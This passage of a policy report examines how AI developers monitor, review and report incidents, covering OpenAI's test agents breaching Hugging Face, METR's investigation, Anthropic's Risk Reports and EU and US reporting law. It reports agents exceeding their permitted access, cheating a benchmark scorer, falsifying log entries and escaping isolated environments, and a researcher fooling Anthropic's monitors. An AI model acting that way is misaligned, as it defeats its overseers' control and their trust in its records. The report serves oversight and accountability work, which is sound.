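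These transcripts also came from testing rather than customer use, so, as with internal deployment, no customer contract restricted safety staff's access to them or required either company to delete them. If Anthropic's earliest incident had happened in ordinary API traffic and no classifier had flagged it, the company would have deleted the transcript by the end of May under its 30-day limit, and the July search would not have found it.

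The same 30-day limit would have removed OpenAI's records of the May warnings by 20 July, but not its records of the intrusion itself. If the agent in the Medicare case was working for an API customer, any unflagged content from June would also have passed the limit by the time OpenAI learned of the access in August.

### What the records allowed afterwards

OpenAI's published timeline starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to the shared server, and dates most later steps to the minute. OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also reconstructed the incident, using more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

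OpenAI also used the records to investigate why the agents behaved this way. Researchers searched millions of past runs, including the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). They found that forbidden probing of computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing because it helped agents complete their tasks.

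ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If someone at OpenAI had looked at this pattern earlier and removed the impossible tasks, the agents might have had less incentive to cheat.

An agent with broad access to a company's systems may be able to alter the logs of its own actions, a weakness that ordinary chat logs lack. Some of the agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained at least one falsified entry, where the command shown was not the one the agent had run. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, but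 it could not rule out that it had missed less obvious ones.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, but OpenAI makes the claim while discussing training, so the two may be describing different runs. In either case, a developer should store agents' logs where the agents cannot reach them. Agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, the day before staff copied the message board, so METR could not be certain that the copy was complete, though it thought significant changes were unlikely.

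### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

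| What METR received | What METR could not see or check |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | Some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning | Parts of many transcripts, and exact times for most actions |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's systems directly; METR had to request data |
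| Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, for the analysis | The main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down |

From this material, METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that is trying to understand the scorer.

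The amount of time and data METR had affected its findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample probably overrepresents agents that took part and includes few that declined or never got that far. On the third visit, METR received nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. METR says it significantly revised its report after each return visit. The report would have been less accurate if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

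Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked samples by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model often accepted the explanations of the agents it was reviewing and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. METR saw no sign that the model lied but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. A model from another developer would have been more independent, though it could have made many of the same mistakes.

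OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. It excluded the May incidents, the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's systems, the safeguards and the company's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew and when therefore comes from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its key findings.

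METR can support the account of what the agents did, but it did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June. To find out, an outside investigator would have needed the alert, the messages between the responders and a record of who approved the decision, none of which would be in an agent's transcript.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also says that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, a pressure that even an honest investigator faces if it depends on invitations.

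One commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and wanted legislation if companies refused.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that for an investigation to be thorough, investigators should be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR could do neither at OpenAI. Still, OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that it said were unredacted, and METR could publish a conclusion that differed from OpenAI's.

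### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

The agents had some monitoring before the attack, because OpenAI was using security tools to check its research systems for suspicious computer activity. But the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour, which examine an agent's reasoning and actions, were not active in the July tests, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site.

In August OpenAI extended those monitors to training and testing, and set time limits for responding to what they find. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The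 monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The second limit would have mattered on 19 July. More than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. A team that followed the new rule would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

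OpenAI also plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a test or notify outsiders. It is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. These changes address the failure of 27 June more directly than better detection does, because staff had already detected the problem that day. Their value depends on whether an on-call employee will stop an expensive experiment at night because of an alert that is probably false.

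OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August while it tightened security. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Eighteen minutes is a great improvement on nine days, but one quick response does not establish how many incidents the system misses.

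In October, OpenAI claimed that its expanded monitoring would have triggered an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. It based this on its own retrospective test, which ran the monitoring on the July records.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first monitor does not flag to a second, more careful monitor. This feature is less publicised but may be more useful for finding unfamiliar problems. The monitoring now covers OpenAI's internal use of its programming agent, Codex, and some customer use, so OpenAI is using part of what it built for its tests to review deployment data.

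Anthropic promised in July to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside partners more rigorously. The OECD's machine-written summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), adds that the company temporarily halted AI training, strengthened its security and made organisational changes. Anthropic's July statement sets no time limit for responding to an alert, whereas OpenAI has a 30-minute rule.

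Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR that would include every transcript and some ability to run the models involved. METR could then put a model in a similar situation and see whether it behaves the same way, which it could not do with the main model at OpenAI.

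## Scheduled risk reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the alert rules OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff have minutes to decide whether one agent's behaviour is dangerous. Developers must also decide, with more time and evidence, whether their models are safe enough to keep in use. Anthropic does this in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises the company's leaders, mostly when a new model is close to release.

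### Who writes and approves Anthropic's Risk Reports

A Risk Report gives Anthropic's view of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by sabotaging the company's own research. The reports began in February 2026 with version 3 of the company's voluntary safety framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally, so the reports matter more, because the company has to explain in them why it is continuing.

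The procedure is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. After they approve the report, it goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers posing similar risks anyway.

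Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, but includes an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must provide test results and, "as appropriate", other evidence. It doesn't have to cite deployment telemetry, but without this data it would struggle to show that its safeguards work.

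Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a very capable new model, since the release may fall between reports. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company missed an earlier version of this requirement. Anthropic did publish a separate report on whether Mythos Preview might take harmful autonomous actions. It revised the requirement in May.

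### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee

OpenAI divides the work differently. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. The group's members are OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns.

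The committee's members also have an unusual legal duty. Not For Private Gain (2026), which scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, says the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before OpenAI could become a public benefit corporation. The most important, in its view, is that directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security matters. This should protect a director who votes to delay a profitable model over a safety problem, but only if the director hears about the problem in time.

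OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about what these bodies read. In the original "beta" version of the framework, OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the technical work and expected it to report regularly to the advisory group, drawing on research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasts. OpenAI does not appear to publish those reports. It does publish a system card with each major launch, which may cite live data, such as the online check for harmful replies about self-harm before the GPT-5.6 release. It has no public equivalent of a half-yearly report on all its models together.

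On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover cyber offence, weapons capable of mass casualties, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on societal effects. Neither company designed its scheduled risk reviews for most of the harms that ChatGPT's users suffered in 2025, so a rise in conversations about suicide could be a serious problem for either company without appearing in its most formal risk review.

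### The evidence in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its latest full report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. Most of its evidence fits into three groups.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release or wider use | Capability scores; assessments of whether models pursue unintended goals | The clearest tests of research ability no longer register improvements |
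| Deployment telemetry and similar logs | Monitoring of agents inside Anthropic; a scan of contractors' conversations with Claude | Depends on which systems keep logs |
| Staff judgement | The final risk ratings; the view that AI has not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | Outsiders can read the reasoning but not much of what lies behind it |

The tests included an unreleased model called Model 2. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so its staff were using a model that had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests.

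Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment as less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through internal use, so the logs most relevant to this risk are those of the company's own use. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal agents, including automated checks after the fact, reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that can block an action.

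Anthropic's staff used their judgement to raise the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had found its own three incidents only after the report's coverage date, but its policy allows a report to include newer information. It then used the new rating in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

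The report's most detailed use of stored conversations concerns a safeguard that had been turned off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers.

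The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

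This is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. Staff read the transcripts Sonnet 5 had flagged, and The Next Web doesn't mention a sample of unflagged ones. Also, with a 30-day limit, a search after the discovery could have covered at most about 9% of the eleven months.

The same gap existed when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, and the report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk at that time from very low to low. It also wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown.

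### What a six-month interval costs

If a harmful event is equally likely on any day and reviewers check records only on the coverage date, every six months, they reach the records of an event three months later on average and six months later at worst. Publication can add another 30 days. If the company deletes unflagged content after 30 days, reviewers can inspect such content from only the last 30 of roughly 182 days, or 16% of the period.

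| Time between reviews | Average wait for review | Average wait for publication 30 days later | Unflagged content left on the coverage date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 16% |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months | 33% |
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | Nearly all |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers read everything on the coverage date. The company deletes another day's content for each day they spend drafting. A company that waits the full 30 days to publish, as Anthropic did in August, will have deleted essentially all the unflagged content from the review period by then. An outside reader who doubts a claim about ordinary API traffic would have nothing from those months to check it against.

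Flags and aggregate counts can preserve some of this evidence. Flagged conversations are kept beyond the 30-day limit. Counts can show whether a known problem is growing, as long as the developer also records total traffic and which classifier produced the counts.

Storing the number of conversations in each score band, as well as the total flagged, helps reviewers compare periods with different thresholds. For example, a developer might flag conversations scoring above 0.8 until the end of March, then lower the threshold to 0.6. If flags rise from 1,000 in March to 2,500 in April, a reviewer in June cannot tell from the totals whether misuse has grown. The counts by score band might show that 2,400 conversations scored above 0.6 in March, which would mean that misuse had barely changed. These counts take up almost no space and do not reveal what anyone wrote.

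If a reviewer suspects in June that a model has been giving subtly bad advice about medicines, figures from February will help only if someone was already counting cases of such advice then.

### Deliberation and speed

The best argument for a scheduled review is that some questions need weeks of work by people who aren't also answering alerts. For example, a METR progress report (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models. Alerts could not have revealed the weakness, because it lay in what the monitors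 failed to notice.

Internal deliberation can also lead a developer to change its rules. By April 2026, Anthropic (2026) had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Two months later, it announced 30-day retention for its strongest models. Anthropic doesn't say that the report led to the policy, but a decision with such large drawbacks for customers clearly needed more than a day of deliberation.

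Scheduled reviews also leave a record. Anthropic had published a rating in February, so it had something specific to correct in August, whereas a stream of alerts contains no comparable judgment. But the record is less useful if the measure changes. In May, Anthropic replaced a threshold for AI that can "significantly help" people develop new biological or chemical weapons with one for AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, it reported that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a reader who only compares whether the models met the threshold in each report would miss how much the threshold had changed.

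The text of a report can also change. After METR reviewed part of the February report, it published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR advised readers to rely on the original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. Because reports can be revised, companies should keep every version available.

Scheduled reviews also create deadlines, and people rush to meet them. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval from three months to six to avoid hurried work. That probably made each round better, but it doubled the average wait for the next one. METR published its outside reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report 97 and 113 days after the coverage date, and Anthropic had released several new models by then.

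Continuous monitoring is much faster than scheduled reviews and can follow changes in use. When an OpenAI model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. Even a monthly review would have been too slow to stop it. But staff who see hundreds of alerts may treat a serious one as routine, and a monitor cannot cover traffic it never receives.

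Both methods missed Anthropic's contractor platforms. The continuous system had no logs from them to analyse, and the periodic reviewers didn't think to look there. More frequent reviews would not have helped unless somebody also checked whether the monitoring covered everything it should. That check seems to be the most valuable task for a scheduled review. Reviewers can test the monitors, look for systems the monitors have missed, and reconsider old alerts as a set, while the monitors handle urgent problems. A serious alert should also be able to start a full review early.

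### An internal audit team with tiered access

Large companies in other industries often have an internal audit function, a team that checks whether controls work and reports to the board instead of to senior management. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt one. He argued that it could find ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

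Auditors need access to sensitive records, but they don't need to read everything. A company could give them three tiers of access to deployment data.

| Tier | What auditors may open | Condition | Example of what they could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts, system settings and access logs | Always available | Traffic that no classifier has checked |
| 2 | Flagged conversations, alerts and staff decisions | The company logs each access | Serious alerts that staff closed too early |
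| 3 | Raw transcripts, including unflagged ones | Written reason and approval from outside the team under review | Harm that no classifier recognises |

The first tier would have been enough to find Anthropic's gap. An auditor could have compared the number of exchanges on the contractor platforms with the number the classifiers had scored. The difference would have been about 12 million a month. The auditor would not have needed to read any conversations or know anything about biology.

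The second tier would have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let a hacking test continue after finding that agents were exchanging messages. An auditor with access to the alert and the staff's discussion could have asked why the information never reached the people who could stop the test.

A harder problem is that auditors depend on the teams they review. Those teams' engineers decide which logs exist, write the queries and explain the results. If an auditor has to ask the monitoring team what an empty log field means, the team may answer honestly but be wrong. To reduce this dependence, the audit team would need its own engineers, direct access to the systems and the freedom to choose its own samples.

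Anthropic's policy calls for an "eyes on everything" system once its models can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The system would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If auditors could use it directly, no single team could decide what they saw. But a central archive would also be an attractive target for a thief, or for an AI agent trying to alter the evidence.

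Auditors are employees, and may own shares or hope to move to another team. Reporting to the board helps only if the board can protect them and is willing to act on bad news. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and called for a change of culture as well as new rules. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that the companies are not "being nearly careful enough". Someone who writes safety reports should have a more useful way to object than resigning, though Robinson's resignation doesn't show that anyone changed his reports.

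Anthropic has some parts of an audit function. Staff can anonymously report violations of its policy, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic also asked an internal Stress-Testing Team and METR whether its redactions were appropriate, and gave both the redacted text (Anthropic, 2025).

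For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the misalignment section candid overall but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one place. The review also criticized Anthropic for removing an informative incident, and it disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over the risk rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them.

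The exercise shows how much a reviewer can find when the authors don't choose the evidence. A model can't replace independent human reviewers, however, because it was reviewing an assessment of itself and closely related models. If it shared a fault with them, it might overlook or hide signs of it.

### What companies keep secret

Trade secrecy can weaken all these reviews. Companies usually protect their secrets through compartmentalisation, giving employees access only to what their role requires. In 2024 Anthropic planned several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, partly to limit the damage a thief or a disloyal employee could do. These barriers can leave a safety reviewer unaware that a relevant experiment exists.

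As a compromise, Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Many people can therefore notice a misleading omission, though they may lack the logs to prove it.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle for outsiders. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had seen scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

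Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially valuable and could show other developers how to speed up AI research, which would increase the risk METR was studying. The second reason is stronger than ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing such a method could do harm even if every reader had good intentions.

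Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without it. This measure differs from METR's comparison with the previous year, but similar evidence bears on both. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the redactions keep readers from seeing much of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an "early warning" threshold.

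The Trust can also request an external review regardless of the model's abilities, but it had not done so when the August report appeared. Anthropic had nevertheless invited METR to comment. One of METR's reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

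Companies also have competitive reasons not to disclose internal deployment. Rivals can learn from a description of an unreleased model how far ahead the company is and which methods work. Critics reply that internal use poses some of the greatest dangers. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that a framework Anthropic had written for legal compliance contained no binding provisions on internal deployments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

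Much useful safety information would be of little use to a competitor. After Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 test runs for unauthorised access, the office of US Representative Casar published a letter asking which period, models and types of test the search covered. Those details would help outsiders judge how complete the search was without revealing how to train a model. Companies could also disclose an incident's date, its severity and how long staff took to notice it without revealing training methods. They should need a stronger reason to withhold such facts than to withhold a training method.

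### Information shared between developers

Developers can also warn one another privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A company that discovers a new way around a common safeguard can tell the others before criminals start using it.

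The agreement is harder to assess than a public report because outsiders do not see most of what the members exchange. It is also voluntary, and a warning may reveal a weakness that the sender would rather hide from competitors. If someone divides a cyberattack between Claude and ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI might have to compare customer accounts or server addresses to notice, and their privacy terms may limit what they can share.

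Public disclosure still matters, since OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs. That search might have started weeks earlier if OpenAI had privately warned other developers in May, when its staff first saw test agents reaching the internet without permission. Anthropic hopes that publishing its failure with the contractor platforms will lead other developers to look for similar gaps.

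A trusted outsider can sometimes compare companies without the companies sharing information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from agents working inside the companies. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The study covered only one month, but it produced an assessment that no developer could have made alone.

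### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, who work inside a developer but answer to another organisation. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable terms.

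This is a large improvement on METR's earlier visits to OpenAI, where it had six days and had to ask for data. An evaluator who works in the building for months can follow up odd results, find out which logs exist and talk to people the company did not list for interviews. Evaluators can also see how staff handle an ordinary week, which no company can fully recreate for a visitor.

Six people working eight hours a day, at five minutes per transcript, would need about 245 working days to read the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July. They will have to rely on automated searches, probably using the company's own models. Having the same level of access as the risk team also doesn't necessarily let them read customers' conversations, because Anthropic says that none of its staff can read retained conversations by default.

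Much of the outside review now depends on METR, which studied agents at four companies in the spring, investigated OpenAI's agents in August, and has reviewed both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, nobody else may be in a position to find it. This is a more practical concern than METR's independence, which some critics doubt. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate of Amodei's. That connection is fairly distant, and METR has published conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own.

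The evaluators' right to publish has not yet faced a difficult test. METR's two November reports on automated research came from an arrangement that predates the pledge and let Anthropic redact non-public information. McCandlish has said that the embedded evaluators are separate from that work. The first serious disagreement between them and Anthropic will show how much the company can withhold by claiming trade secrecy, even without a veto.

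## What EU and US law requires developers to monitor and report

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own schedules for risk reviews and can change them. Since 2025, the European Union and California have imposed duties that companies cannot drop as easily, and New York and Illinois are adding more. These laws have fairly detailed rules for reporting incidents, but few about the records a developer needs to notice them.

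### Binding duties and a voluntary code in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model will cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the main provision, lists the duties of companies that provide such models. They must test each model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against cyberattacks. They must also "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties are binding, but Article 55 gives no deadline in days and does not mention logs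 or retention periods.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Breaking the Code is not automatically illegal, but a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission in some other way that it meets Article 55.

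The Commission's guidelines on the Act, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), state that companies must assess systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life, and may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals. On this reading, a developer that assessed a model only before release would not comply with Article 55, whether or not it had signed the Code.

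### Monitoring, updates and outside access under the Code

Signatories to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, promise "appropriate" monitoring of a model from its release until they withdraw it, to find out whether its risks are still acceptable. The chapter gives eleven example methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, records of rule-breaking and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use any particular method. If they offer their own application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, they must monitor the model there too.

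A developer could do much of this without anyone reading a conversation, and the chapter sets no minimum period for keeping conversations. This monitoring also begins only at release. Signatories' broader promise to assess risk throughout development covers a model that staff use internally for months before then, mainly through lighter tests at points the signatories choose.

Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and describes how people have used the model so far. It must update the report if something seriously weakens that explanation, such as a change in use, an incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Anthropic set the same maximum interval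 for its Risk Reports.

The AI Office receives these reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so it can check evidence that a company withholds from the public as a trade secret. Signatories include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks, but they do not have to include samples of customers' conversations.

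The access that the Code guarantees outside evaluators is similarly limited. Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning if available. A signatory normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. With this access, an evaluator could test whether a model will help someone make a poison, but could not find out how often customers ask for such help. METR was able to study transcripts at OpenAI in August 2026 because OpenAI agreed to supply them. The Code's access rules would not have guaranteed this.

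### Serious incidents in the EU

The Code turns "without undue delay" into four deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

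The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause, covering the inputs that led to the harmful outputs and any related patterns from monitoring. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

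The Code says that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, and gives this as a reason to record it in advance. However, the Code's five-year retention rule covers only the documentation that a company gathers for incident reporting, so the rule does not stop the company from deleting an unflagged conversation that later turns out to matter.

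The AI Act sets some binding deadlines in days, but they apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, again counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Those providers must also tell the authorities before they alter a system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. Article 55 has no equivalent rule about preserving evidence.

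### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have additional duties. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly summarised in a committee analysis as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mayer Brown (2025) lists exclusions, such as a risk from information already public in much the same form.

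California's frontier AI law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred and loss of control over a model, when that loss causes death or bodily injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

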